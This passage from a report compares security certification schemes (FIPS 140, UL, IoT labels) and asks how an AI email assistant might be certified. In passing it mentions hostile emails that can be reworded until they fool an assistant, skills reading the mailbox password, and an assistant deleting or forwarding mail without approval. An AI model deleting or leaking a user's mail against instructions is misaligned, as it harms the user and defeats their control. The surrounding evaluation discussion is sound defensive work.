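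Small organizations also have to learn what the rules are. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) complains that FIPS 140-3, the current version, is "basically an empty pointer" to an international standard behind a paywall. NIST replaces parts of that standard with its own publications, one of which only refers readers to a web page. In February 2026 Geomys could not submit a module because its approval for randomness had stalled. NIST's comments suggested that it might need data the laboratory had never requested, under procedures Geomys could not find published anywhere. A volunteer project could practice the algorithm tests for free, but it would struggle to learn the rules.

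### The queue, 2020 to 2026

NIST already reported a significant backlog in September 2020, when it began accepting submissions under FIPS 140-3. *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through validation, gives government waiting times of 620 to 728 days for FIPS 140-3 modules between October 2023 and May 2024, compared with about 400 days for modules under the old version. By then, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard.

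On February 21, 2024, NIST offered provisional validation, later renamed interim validation, to modules submitted before 2024. These certificates lasted two years instead of five. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), by the laboratory atsec, acknowledged that they also gave less assurance because NIST reviewed the modules less rigorously. Corsec warned that agencies might reject the certificates.

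The laboratories disagreed about whether the measure had worked. atsec called the queue "much improved" in late 2024, but Lawlor reported a year later that the measure had not significantly shortened waiting times. His figures for September 2025 support his view. NIST had 236 modules in process and about 15 people in the program, which had issued seven validations in August and September. NIST aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by the middle of 2026. To do this, it planned to review some modules, such as level 1 software, more narrowly.

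The sec-certs project keeps daily copies of NIST's lists, so readers can check the progress. FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for US agencies, counted 285 modules in active review and 234 in laboratories in July 2026, but gave the total as 521 instead of 519 (FedRAMP, 2026). The figure of 285 also looks too high or out of date, because sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) lists only 244 modules in NIST's process on July 24. The table combines the better counts, taking the summer figures from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* and *FIPS 140 Implementations Under Test*.

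| Date | In NIST's process | In laboratories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 24, 2025 | 236 | 243 | Lawlor |
| July 24 and 30, 2026 | 244 | 239 | sec-certs |
| August 18, 2026 | 200 | 240 | sec-certs |
| November 30 and 28, 2026 | 181 | 226 | NIST |

NIST missed its mid-2026 target but had nearly met it by the end of November. In late July more than 30 modules were waiting for a reviewer. On November 30 NIST listed 13 as waiting, nine of which had reached that stage since October 28. The other four, all from companies in the SK hynix group, had waited since 2025. About 50 modules were back with the laboratories, which had to answer NIST's comments, so NIST's staff were no longer the only bottleneck.

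Waiting times fell as well. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* and its counterpart for Google show that an Intel module that joined the list in June 2025 stayed there for 341 days, while a Google module that joined in January 2026 stayed for 192. ABI Research's estimate of almost two years before review can begin fits 2024 better than late 2026. NIST issued certificate 5247 on April 27, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Search* lists certificate 5501 as issued on August 24. That is 254 certificates in four months, compared with seven in two months the previous year. Some of the gain probably came from examining less, given NIST's plan for narrower reviews, and the counts can't show whether reviewers now miss more mistakes.

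The improvement came late for many vendors, because NIST retired all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates on September 21, 2026. According to FedRAMP, cloud providers whose new modules were still in the queue could switch to a different module with a current certificate, stay on the retired one, or move to the new one before NIST had approved it. FedRAMP told them to record either of the last two as an open vulnerability and declined to advise on the choice. On November 28, NIST still listed the main cryptographic library of Windows 11 version 24H2 as in laboratory testing, where it had been since April 2025.

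The retired modules contained the same code on September 22 as on September 20. A certificate can therefore lapse even if the product has not changed, so a buyer has to find out whether a certificate is missing because of a flaw or only because a date passed.

### OpenSSL and the frozen module

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts a large share of the world's web traffic. Its developers had no sales revenue to pay for validation. In the early 2000s a medical logistics program in the US Defense Department wanted to use OpenSSL and, with Hewlett-Packard, funded a validation through the nonprofit Open Source Software Institute. The validation took about five years. NIST certified the module in early 2006, withdrew the certificate later that year and issued another in February 2007. Later sponsors included the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the Department of Homeland Security and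 companies that needed validation on their own platforms.

OpenSSL's developers put the cryptographic functions into a separate package and froze its source code. To rely on the certificate, users had to build that exact source with prescribed commands and link it to the ordinary OpenSSL library, which continued to receive new releases. When a program started in approved mode, the module computed a checksum of its own code and would not run if the result was wrong. This separation let the developers fix a flaw in the ordinary library the day they learned of it without affecting the certificate, but even a one-line fix to the frozen code had to go back through validation. NIST now recommends fixing a known risk first and then seeking expedited revalidation, which makes the choice between patching and staying certified easier, though developers still have to make it.

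Other companies could reuse the work in two ways. They could use the unmodified module on a platform that the certificate covered, or pay for a certificate in their own name for the same code, which the industry calls a rebrand. Lawlor still recommends rebranding OpenSSL's module to reduce risk and delay. SafeLogic, which sells validated modules, advertises rebrands "in as little as eight weeks". On NIST's list of November 30, 2026, eight modules from six vendors have OpenSSL in their names. They are not necessarily rebrands, and vendors may have changed the code, but much of the work is probably repeated from one application to the next.

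This is the most encouraging precedent for an open-source agent. Organizations that wanted to use the software in regulated settings had a reason to pay, so the volunteers did not need to find the money themselves. But sponsors choose what they pay for. Before the Heartbleed bug was disclosed in 2014, OpenSSL's sponsors had paid for work on the frozen module, while the code around it had few paid reviewers. After the disclosure, Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's validations, wrote that the project's foundation received only about $2,000 a year in donations and depended on commercial contracts.

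### Heartbleed and Dual EC

Heartbleed was a bug in the surrounding code. OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL did not verify. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords or private keys.

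The code for these messages lay outside the validated boundary, so the certificate remained accurate. This was little help to the server's owner, because a software module shares memory with the program that uses it, and a key that the module had generated correctly could leak through the faulty function outside the boundary. Vendors still have good commercial reasons to draw the boundary narrowly. Lawlor advises them to choose the smallest usable one, noting that there are "no brownie points for larger scope".

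The same could happen to an email assistant whose vendor had certified only the code that enforces permissions. That code might block every unapproved deletion while another part of the harness leaked the mailbox password. An attacker with the password could delete the mail without using the assistant.

OpenSSL's Dual EC generator failed inside the cryptographic module's boundary. Dual EC was a NIST-standardized method for generating random numbers, and OpenSSL's developers had included it in the module at a sponsor's request. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in the standard could have kept secret information that would let them predict the output. Reports in 2013, drawing on documents from Edward Snowden, strengthened the suspicion that NSA had planted this weakness.

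In December 2013 Marquess announced that researchers at Johns Hopkins University had found a bug that made the Dual EC generator impossible to use. The generator had still passed the algorithm tests, and the module had its certificate. The tests ran the generator in a special mode with fixed inputs, which skipped a self-check that always failed in ordinary operation. Apparently no customer had tried to use Dual EC, or the problem would have been found sooner. The developers decided not to fix the bug because a fix would have needed NIST's approval and few people still wanted the generator.

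The bug shows that a laboratory can test a function thoroughly in one mode without running it the way a customer would. An evaluation of an email assistant could miss a fault in the same way if the laboratory used a simulated mailbox that bypassed part of the harness. The suspected weakness in Dual EC is a more serious objection to the validation scheme. Because the tests check whether a module follows the standard, not whether the standard is safe, a working version of Dual EC would also have passed, and it would have been more dangerous than the broken one.

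### Go's yearly snapshots

More recently, Go's developers made a frozen module much easier to use by including it in the language's standard library, as *The FIPS 140-3 Go Cryptographic Module* (Valsorda, McCarney and Shoemaker, 2025) describes. Programs use the current code by default, and a developer who needs validated cryptography sets one build option to use the frozen snapshot instead. A buyer can run a command to see which snapshot a finished program contains, without trusting the vendor's description.

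Geomys leads the validation. Google and other companies pay it to include the platforms they care about, and Geomys funded some others itself for Go users. The laboratory tested 23 combinations of operating system and hardware. Google's contract provides for at least one validation a year and allows extra ones if someone finds a security problem in the module.

Even with this preparation, the first certificate took a long time. The developers froze version 1.0.0 in early 2025 and released it with Go 1.24 that February. It appeared on NIST's list on May 20, 2025, and waited 200 days for a reviewer, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. In October 2025, while the module was still in the queue, Geomys had to amend the frozen code to meet a requirement. NIST issued the certificate on April 27, 2026, 342 days after the listing. By then Go had reached version 1.26, and Geomys had just submitted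 the next snapshot.

Valsorda and colleagues note that some regulated environments accept a module before it is certified, once it is on NIST's list. This makes the delay less harmful, but buyers then rely on a laboratory's report that NIST has not yet reviewed. NIST warns that being on the list does not guarantee validation.

The certificate is also narrower than its title suggests. NIST's *Certificate #5247* validates the module only at level 1 and in its approved mode. It includes a caveat that there is no assurance of the minimum strength of the keys the module generates, probably because version 1.0.0 depends on randomness from outside its boundary. The next version has its own source of randomness, which NIST has approved separately.

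Cisco has already reused the work. In June 2026 it published the security policy for its own module, which is "based on the Geomys Go Cryptographic Module" (Cisco, 2026). Open-source maintainers could copy this arrangement more easily than OpenSSL's five-year effort, but it still depends on a company with specialist staff and on customers with a legal reason to pay.

### Do the tests improve security?

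Valsorda and colleagues, who had reason to praise the scheme, wrote that FIPS 140 "doesn't necessarily improve security". They found that exceeding the requirements can make compliance harder. For example, one common digital signature method needs a fresh secret number for each signature, and a faulty random number generator can expose the private key. Go protected against this by mixing the private key and the message with random data, but the standard had no explicit provision for the combination. The developers could have adopted a weaker method that the standard did allow. Instead, they used half a dozen documents to prove that a modified version of the stronger method complied. A team with less expertise or money would probably have adopted the weaker one.

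The best evidence for the scheme is the errors that vendors had to fix before they could get a certificate. According to a survey NIST published in the early 2000s, laboratories found security flaws in nearly half of the modules they tested and flaws in about a quarter of the algorithm implementations. The vendors had considered these products ready for testing. A user may never notice an error in an encryption function, because the program can still encrypt and decrypt its own messages, but comparing its output with known answers exposes the error immediately.

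Such a comparison does not show that the module is safe in every respect. Some chips affected by ROCA had both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certificates. Their keys worked correctly in each individual test, but the chips picked them from too restricted a set. In addition to validation, the Go developers had the security company Trail of Bits audit their cryptographic code.

NIST is trying to extend automation from the algorithm tests to the rest of the process. Laboratories would submit evidence in a standard format that software can check against the rules, leaving fewer documents for reviewers to read. Lawlor described this as a prototype in October 2025. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, invited comments on a draft guide until June 1, 2026 (*New Publication*). A plan for adoption was on the program of a conference in April 2026, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic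 Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026). Automation could shorten the review, but someone still has to decide whether the module's boundary makes sense.

A certifier could adapt the algorithm tests to the code that enforces an agent's permissions. Suppose an email assistant has 20 tools, three possible settings for each (allow, ask or block) and a record of whether the user has approved the action. That gives 120 combinations, each with one correct decision, and a server could test all of them whenever the code changed. The laboratory would also have to confirm that the assistant cannot reach the mailbox without going through the permission code, and that this code behaves the same in ordinary use as under test.

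## UL: from electrical safety to software and AI products

Most demand for Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certification comes from government purchasing rules, whereas UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, got its start from fire insurers. Its mark appears on household products such as toasters and hair dryers, and for more than a century its inspectors have returned to factories to check that the goods on sale still match the sample that passed. UL has tried to extend its certification to software and, from 2025, to AI products.

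### Fire insurers and the first label

The 1893 Chicago world's fair had miles of new electrical wiring in buildings made of plaster and jute, and fire insurers considered refusing to cover it. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, and wrote the policies at least partly because of his inspections, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorized history, *Engineering Progress* (2016). Merrill's employer in Boston had already turned down his idea of testing electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the Chicago insurers and some manufacturers backed it, and he set up a laboratory above a fire station.

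Merrill's first report, in March 1894, was on an asbestos paper that its maker sold as fireproof insulation. He found that it was fireproof but did not insulate. UL and other fire experts later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, and it proved deadly to people who inhaled it. The fire test had been accurate, but it did not cover the danger of inhaling asbestos.

Insurers had good reason to want accurate reports, because they paid when a building burned. In 1917 UL separated its finances from theirs and began to rely on manufacturers' fees, which created the same conflict of interest as in Common Criteria. Some of UL's practices reduced the effect of this conflict. Manufacturers paid whether they passed or failed, and only about half of the products passed. Councils of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, had to approve the findings. In 1916 a test took a month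 on average, which is less time than Common Criteria certification usually takes.

UL began its label service in 1906, partly in response to a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theater that killed 602 people. The theater's extinguishers had been little more than tubes of baking soda. A label showed buyers that UL had checked the product, and UL kept checking after the first test. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 address in which Merrill told a fire protection conference that "a laboratory test of a sample ware is, of itself, insufficient." By then 60 percent of UL's work took place outside the laboratory. Inspectors visited about 1,000 factories, daily where necessary, and labeled only goods that matched the approved sample. Merrill thought this also protected honest manufacturers from competitors who could otherwise undercut them by lowering quality.

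In some industries, UL also collected products that people had used for months or years and tested them again. This retesting is a more useful precedent for software than the factory visits, because all copies of a release are identical. An inspector could examine a sample of installed email assistants, with their owners' consent, to see which skills and permissions they have gained since installation.

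The nature of the hazards made UL's work easier too. A thin wire overheats under a given current today as it did in 1906, so a good test stayed good for years. Fires were also hard to hide. UL's newsletter listed fires and accidents with electrical causes, and insurers could see from their own claims whether a labeled product kept causing house fires.

### Schneier's case against a UL for software

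Computer security people have long wanted something similar. *Cyberspace Underwriters Laboratories* (Tan, 1999), by a member of the hacker group L0pht, proposed certifying every version of a security product and auditing installations in the field. The model was UL's ratings for safes. UL gives skilled safecrackers a safe, a set of permitted tools and a time limit. A TL-30 rating means that the safe withstood 30 minutes of attack with tools that did not include torches or explosives. Insurers use the ratings to decide how much money they will cover in each safe. If the manufacturer changes the design, the new version needs a new test.

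The cryptographer Bruce Schneier opposed the idea in *Cyber Underwriters Lab?* (2001) and in a longer version, *Are we ready for a cyber-UL?* (2001). He was responding to a plan by the Center for Internet Security, a new organization unrelated to UL, to rate computer systems from 1 to 10. Some of his objections are more consistent than others with what UL had done.

Schneier argued that network security changed too quickly to rate, with a couple of dozen new vulnerabilities in major products every week. Safes also face human attackers, so the existence of an attacker does not by itself rule out a rating. Software is harder to rate because attacks on it spread so easily. A new way to open a safe still requires a skilled burglar in the room, but once somebody publishes a software attack, others can repeat it with almost no effort. Schneier asked what would then happen to a server rated 10.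 Tan added that a burglar has to finish before the staff arrive on Monday, while a hacker has unlimited time, so a rating in minutes loses its meaning. Both points apply to agents, since an email that fools one copy of an assistant will probably fool many others, and the attacker can keep rewording it until it works.

Complexity is a stronger objection to certifying software than it was to certifying electrical goods. Schneier estimated that testing any reasonably large program would cost millions of dollars, guarantee nothing and have to be repeated after each update. Common Criteria evaluations usually cost less, but only because they examine a limited set of claims.

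Configuration is a weaker difference between software and electrical products, because both have had trouble with it. Schneier wrote that the biggest problem with firewalls was how people set them up. In the 1920s, householders extended their wiring with lamp cord, and Underwriters Laboratories (UL) campaigned to get electricians to remove this "home brew" work. UL later listed companies that install burglar alarms, and a company that failed spot checks could lose its listing. A certification scheme can therefore cover configuration where professionals do the installing, but the owner of an email assistant usually sets it up alone and soon changes the settings again.

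The most serious difference is that software lacks loss data. Thieves who copy a file leave the original where it was, and Schneier believed that most network intrusions were never noticed. Tan, who wanted a software UL, conceded this and added that companies that did notice preferred to keep quiet. After Citibank disclosed a break-in, it became known as the bank that got hacked. Without a count of losses, an insurer cannot tell whether certified products are safer or what discount they deserve. GAO found the same gap at NIAP five years later. Agents will produce both failures that users notice and failures that they don't. Summer Yue could see her messages disappearing, but she might never have known if the assistant had forwarded ten of them to a stranger.

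Schneier also worried that makers of less popular products might be unable to pay for evaluation, and that a certifier would need courage to fail Microsoft. He feared an "extort-a-standard" body, where companies would buy its seal mainly to avoid looking careless. Still, he expected insurers to drive network security eventually, and thought some form of independent testing was inevitable.

### A laboratory that vendors do not pay

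Peiter Zatko, another L0pht member, and Sarah Zatko, a former NSA mathematician, built the Cyber Independent Testing Lab, which avoids several of these objections. The lab chose which programs to examine and bought them or downloaded trial copies. Peiter Zatko told Knake in *Q&A With Peiter Zatko (aka Mudge)* that a commercial body would have the wrong incentives. He modeled the lab on Consumer Reports, the magazine that tests household products, and started it with $600,000 from DARPA, the Ford Foundation and the magazine's publisher.

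They dealt with complexity by measuring less. Their software inspected finished programs, without needing the source code, for more than 300 signs of careful or careless construction. One check was whether a program stops code from running in memory reserved for data, a common route for attackers. Peiter Zatko compared this to checking whether a car has seatbelts and airbags. By July 2016 the laboratory had examined about 12,000 programs, according to The Intercept's *A Famed Hacker Is Grading Thousands of Programs* (2016). That is roughly $50 of funding per program, compared with the millions of dollars in Schneier's estimate.

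The scores ran from 0 to 100 and let buyers compare similar products. Google's Chrome scored higher than Safari, and Firefox came last, with a standard protection switched off. Microsoft's Office for Mac lacked basic safeguards because Microsoft built it with decade-old tools. Peiter Zatko had worked for Google, but he said automated scoring and an outside technical board guarded against bias.

Sarah Zatko said that a very low score guaranteed that a program had vulnerabilities, but a high score did not show that it had none. The laboratory planned to confirm this by fuzzing a sample of programs, which means feeding them large amounts of odd input to see whether they crash. Its goal in 2016 was to show that low scores predicted real flaws with 90 percent accuracy. Joshua Corman, who founded the security group I Am The Cavalry, welcomed the project but told The Intercept that the scores were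 only one indicator of risk.

This arrangement would suit an open-source agent better than anything in Common Criteria. The volunteers would not have to apply or pay, and a computer could score each weekly release. The Zatkos' checks would reveal little about prompt injection, since they cover how a program was built, not what a model does with a stranger's email. But similar checks for a harness could test whether the email assistant by default asks before deleting, and whether a newly installed skill can read the mailbox password. A poor result would be informative, as it was for the browsers, even if a good one proved little.

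### UL 2900 and its uptake

UL launched its own Cybersecurity Assurance Program in April 2016, based on a new standard, UL 2900. A laboratory fuzzes the product's interfaces, scans it for known vulnerabilities and malware, and analyzes its source code and finished program for common weaknesses. Testers then try to break in using the flaws these tests found. The laboratory also checks protections such as passwords, encryption and how the product receives updates. This testing goes further than the Zatkos' scoring and needs the vendor's cooperation.

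Researchers complained that they could not read the standard without paying. The Security Ledger's *UL Charges for Cyber Standards, Draws Scrutiny* (2016) gave the price as $402 to $500. Brian Knopf of I Am The Cavalry objected that researchers could not vet or improve the requirements. Boing Boing's *UL has a new, opaque certification process for cybersecurity* argued that UL was subject to Schneier's principle that anyone can design a system that they themselves cannot break. UL replied that the fees recovered its development costs, that anybody could buy the standard, and that more than 30 security experts had contributed. Manufacturers can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that price is enough to put off a volunteer who might have found a mistake for free. The paywall behind FIPS 140-3 similarly irritated Geomys.

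Manufacturers were slow to sign up for other reasons. In July 2016, about 100 products were being certified, according to CNX Software's *UL Goes Beyond Electrical Safety with UL 2900 IoT Security Standard* (2016). The following year, CyberScoop's *UL now wants to be ubiquitous in cybersecurity* reported that only a handful had finished, including a smart TV, a component for industrial control systems and a program for sharing encrypted information. The medical part of the standard had better prospects. Black Duck's *What is UL 2900?* notes that the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recognized it in June 2018. Makers of ordinary household devices had no such regulator to satisfy.

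In CE Pro's *UL IoT Safety Rating System Aims to Set Cybersecurity Bar* (2019), UL's Laurens van Oijen admitted that UL 2900 "set the bar too high" for most manufacturers. In May 2019 UL introduced an easier rating with five levels, from bronze to diamond, and published the requirements on its website. In FierceElectronics' *UL aims to put a security rating on every connected device*, van Oijen said that several dozen manufacturers had obtained ratings for hundreds of products. UL may have examined far fewer separate designs, since GE Appliances received gold for its whole range of smart appliances.

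Van Oijen also said demand remained limited because manufacturers saw security as a cost and the rating was voluntary, "a carrot, not a stick". Corman had hoped in 2016 that the mere existence of UL 2900 would interest insurers, and insurers including AIG did approach the Zatkos for data. But nobody had the kind of power over the maker of a smart light bulb that fire insurers had over building owners in the 1890s, when they could threaten to leave a building uninsured.

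### Hoverboards and a regulator's threat

In 2016 UL also published a standard that manufacturers could not ignore, UL 2272, for the self-balancing scooters known as hoverboards. Hoverboards had begun catching fire in late 2015, often because of faulty lithium-ion batteries. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission counted 52 fires in 24 states between December 1, 2015 and February 17, 2016, with more than $2 million in property damage. By early February UL was accepting hoverboards for testing under the new requirements.

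On February 18, 2016, the commission told manufacturers, importers and retailers in a letter that hoverboards that did not meet UL 2272 posed an unreasonable risk of fire. It warned that it might seize them at the border or seek a recall of any already in shops. That July, ten companies recalled about 501,000 hoverboards.

UL could move this fast because the hazard was narrow and could be reproduced in a laboratory. The tests cover the battery, the charger and the electrical drive. A tester can overcharge a battery pack, short-circuit it or drop it, and see whether it burns. UL could run these tests without deciding what makes a hoverboard trustworthy overall, so a certified one can still throw its rider.

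Some agent failures are almost as specific. A tester could give an email assistant a mailbox of 50,000 messages, tell it to wait for approval before deleting anything, and count the deletions. A group of experts could probably write that requirement in a few weeks. Enforcing it would be harder than enforcing the requirement for hoverboards, because customs officers can open the containers hoverboards arrive in, while people download open-source agents directly and anyone can publish a modified copy.

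### UL 3115 and its first AI certificates

UL's testing business now belongs to UL Solutions, a for-profit company that UL's nonprofit organizations control. On October 31, 2025, UL Solutions published UL 3115, a set of safety requirements for AI-based products. UL 3115 is an Outline of Investigation, which UL Solutions (2025) defines as its own safety criteria for technology that has no established UL standard yet. UL 2272 also began as an outline. The company can revise an outline quickly, and a product that meets one may carry the UL Mark.

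UL 3115's requirements apply to many kinds of product and concern how a vendor designs, develops and deploys the AI. They include robustness, risk management, transparency, data handling and human oversight, according to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*. The company contrasts UL 3115, which leads to a certificate for a particular product, with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages AI.

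When UL Solutions launched the service, it spoke of "testing and assessments". Six months later its chief scientist, Robert Slone, said in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that the company was delivering the service "entirely through document review". Customers submit documents showing how they built their systems, and UL Solutions examines them. This is hard to reconcile with Slone's statement in the same interview that "we test how a system responds under different conditions". His account of document review describes current practice more specifically, so it is safer for a buyer to rely on. The certificate names a product, as a Common Criteria certificate does, but the evidence behind it is therefore closer to that of a process audit.

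Document review has some value. In a paper for NIST on consumer software labels, UL argued that vendors often misinterpret basic requirements, and that an outside assessor helps even with minimal testing. UL sells such assessments, but the point is reasonable, and Common Criteria vendors similarly told GAO that evaluation had improved their development work. A reviewer might notice, for example, that a vendor has no plan for withdrawing a faulty model. But Merrill thought that even a laboratory test was insufficient on its own, and UL 3115 customers were getting their certificates without a laboratory test.

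UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two on March 12, 2026. One went to an AI agent in Qcells' energy management system for data centers. The agent forecasts electricity supply and demand, coordinates on-site equipment and advises the operators, who remain in control. The other went to Omniconn Platform 4.0, which monitors and controls building systems such as cooling. According to the announcement, the assessments confirmed the products' "robustness, reliability, transparency and accountability", and the Qcells agent "remains reliable" as operations become more autonomous.

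Two months later, Slone was more modest, saying that UL Solutions does not declare AI safe in a broad sense and that a certificate means a specific version met defined requirements for a specific use at a particular time. If the March assessments also relied on documents, as they probably did, the certificates attest that the two companies documented suitable safeguards for those uses. They are weak evidence of how either system behaves when a sensor fails or an attacker feeds it false data. Slone emphasizes monitoring and recertification, which would bring UL 3115 closer to continuous certification. But each new certificate would still depend on the vendor's documents unless UL Solutions adds tests.

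A software-only agent could probably qualify. UL Solutions says it can evaluate a wide range of AI-based products and systems, and both of the first certificates went to software, although that software manages physical equipment. The requirement to judge a product against its intended use is a bigger obstacle. Qcells can describe its agent's job in a paragraph and list the equipment the agent may coordinate. The maker of a general-purpose agent cannot do this, because users decide what the agent is for when they connect their accounts and install skills. The maker could still apply to certify a restricted version, such as an email assistant with no outside skills. Its documents would presumably state that the assistant asks before deleting anything, but a reviewer who only read them could not tell whether it would still ask when working in an inbox as large as Yue's.

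## Security labels for consumer devices

Shoppers choosing a baby monitor will not read a 251-page Security Target, so several governments have introduced or planned security labels for the box. These labels reduce the result of a certification, or of a manufacturer's self-declaration, to a mark or a row of asterisks. They have a much shorter record than Common Criteria or UL's mark, but they are a closer precedent for an AI agent that changes weekly, because their designers expected products to receive updates for years after the sale.

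### Support periods, registries and expiry dates

The manufacturer prints the label once, but the software in the device keeps changing. Label schemes deal with this partly through a support period, during which the manufacturer promises to supply security updates. A laboratory cannot test that promise in advance, but the buyer can see when the support period ends.

A label can also link to a registry, an online list of labeled products that the scheme keeps current. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose this approach in *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), its rules for a label called the Cyber Trust Mark. A shopper would scan a QR code on the package to see how long support lasts and how to configure the device safely. If researchers found a serious flaw, an administrator could change the registry entry the same day, even though boxes in shops still carried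 the mark. A registry also helps expose forgeries. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) asks the public to report any product that carries its label but isn't on its list.

Finally, the label can expire. In Singapore it lasts for as long as the device receives security updates, up to three years, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore announces IoT cybersecurity labeling scheme*. A TP-Link router in CSA's *CLS Full Product List* has a label that runs from November 19, 2026 to November 18, 2029. An internet camera's label ran only from November 2023 to the end of 2025, according to CSA's *Ezviz CS-TY1*, perhaps because the manufacturer had promised updates only until then.

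A vendor loses Singapore's label if it stops updating a product, whereas under Common Criteria each update moves the product away from the certified version. Singapore's rules give manufacturers a better incentive, but they also mean that a device may soon run software that no laboratory has examined. If a manufacturer issued a faulty update the day after a test, the label would probably stay in place until somebody noticed.

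A registry could be more useful for an agent than for a baby monitor. A shopper might scan the monitor's code once, but an email assistant's harness could check its own registry entry every time it starts and warn the user if the scheme had withdrawn approval for that release. However, the label would need to expire after weeks instead of years, and the developer would find it hard to keep a support promise if another company supplied the model and could retire it.

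### Singapore's four levels

Singapore launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020, at first for Wi-Fi routers and smart home hubs. CSA waived the application fees for a year and extended the scheme to all kinds of consumer devices in January 2021. The label has one to four asterisks, and a manufacturer has to pass the lower levels before a higher one. The table combines the requirements in CSA's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*, the fees in its *CLS(IoT) Updates* and the foreign schemes in its *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*.

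| Level | What the manufacturer has to show | How a laboratory checks it | Application fee (Singapore dollars) | Matching foreign scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No universal default passwords, a commitment to updates, and a way to report flaws | Reviews the manufacturer's declaration | 57 | UK minimum rules; Japan's STAR-1 label |
| 2 | All mandatory requirements of a European standard, EN 303 645 | Reviews the manufacturer's declaration | 142 | Germany's IT Security Label |
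| 3 | Secure development, and no known critical weaknesses in the software | Scans the finished software | 633 | South Korea's Basic certificate |
| 4 | Basic resistance to common attacks | Tries to break in | 2,347 | None |

The maker of a home security camera applying for level 1 declares that its cameras do not share a default password, that it will supply updates and that outsiders can report vulnerabilities to it. These requirements are modest but useful. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over home routers and cameras, largely by trying common default passwords, and its operators used them to cut off much of the internet on the US East Coast. A camera with a unique password would have resisted that method.

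For level 2, the manufacturer declares that the camera meets every mandatory requirement in EN 303 645, which has 14 broad provisions for consumer devices. CSA used to accept applications at both levels without a laboratory review. Since April 2025, an approved laboratory has had to review them first, using CSA's guide to what evidence to look for in each case. The evidence still comes from the manufacturer, so the laboratory's role resembles UL Solutions' document review of AI products.

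At level 3, the laboratory begins to examine the camera's software itself. Automated tools search the finished program for malware, known vulnerabilities and critical weaknesses. Since September 2023, the manufacturer and laboratory have also had to account for every known vulnerability in the software's components, including those in a list the manufacturer supplies. Patel recommended a similar list for Common Criteria. The manufacturer must also consider security throughout development, for example by working out how someone might attack the camera.

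At level 4 the laboratory tries to break into the device. CSA describes the result as basic resistance to common attacks, so even four asterisks do not mean the camera would withstand a capable attacker who targeted it.

An email assistant could go through a similar sequence. At level 1, its developers might declare that each installation has its own credentials and that they will fix reported flaws. Even a volunteer project could probably do this. The level 3 scan would cover only the harness, and nobody would send the assistant hostile emails until level 4.

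### Cost, time and uptake in Singapore

CSA cut its fees for levels 2 to 4 in April 2025. The level 4 fee fell from 3,810 to 2,347 Singapore dollars, less than half of what NIST charged in fiscal 2017 to review a module at FIPS 140's lowest level. But these are only application fees, and a manufacturer now also needs a laboratory at every level. The level 2 fee fell by about two-thirds on the day the laboratory review became compulsory, so manufacturers may now pay some of what they saved to the laboratory.

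The time labelling takes is harder to establish. A business-registration site's page on the *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT (Level 1)* lists a processing time of one day per application. If that is right, CSA adds almost no delay at level 1, though the figure presumably excludes the laboratory's review and the manufacturer's preparation. It also doesn't show how long a penetration test takes.

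CSA's registry had 897 entries in late November 2026. An earlier version, CSA's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, had 463, with the newest label dated March 2025. The later count includes archived products and the earlier one may not, so uptake may not have doubled. The total also combines all four levels, so a router that passed a penetration test counts the same as one whose maker only declared that it met the baseline.

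Some of these manufacturers were required to get a label. Singapore's telecommunications regulator requires one on every home router sold in the country, because an attacker who controls the router can reach the devices behind it. In March 2026 the government announced plans to raise the compulsory level from 1 to 2 by 2027, according to MDDI's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026). Singapore has thus used a voluntary label to prepare manufacturers and laboratories for a mandatory one. A government could do the same with agents, starting with those that hold passwords or make payments.

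### Recognition abroad

Singapore's CSA has agreements with Germany, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom so that manufacturers don't have to repeat the same tests in every country. It has another with the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry body with its own label. Germany accepts products at Singapore's level 2 and above, and South Korea accepts level 3 and above as equivalent to its Basic certificate. A Singapore label at any level counts as compliance with the UK's rules.

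Manufacturers may still have extra work to do when one country recognizes another's label. Under an agreement with Japan that began on June 1, 2026, a product with a Singapore label gets a simplified application for Japan's entry-level label. The manufacturer may still have to supply more evidence on nine requirements that Singapore's level 1 covers partly or not at all. Most products going from Japan's label to Singapore's need extra evidence on only one requirement. Two entry-level labels can therefore look alike in a shop but have noticeably different requirements.

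These agreements also depend on both schemes staying open. Finland and Singapore recognized each other's labels from 2021, but Finland decided to close its scheme and the agreement ended on August 1, 2025. An official at CSA told Cybersecurity Magazine that agreements between pairs of countries were only a short-term solution and that continuing to add them would be unsustainable. Singapore has worked on an international standard, ISO/IEC 27404, that gives labeling schemes a common framework. Agents would need a similar framework from the start, since people in many countries can download the same release on the same day.

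### The US Cyber Trust Mark

A product either has the US label or lacks it. Laboratories will test a device's mobile app and cloud services as well as the device itself, according to Grace Burkard of ioXt Alliance, the nonprofit that now leads the program (Collins 2026, *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*). This scope is wider than the one many vendors choose under Common Criteria.

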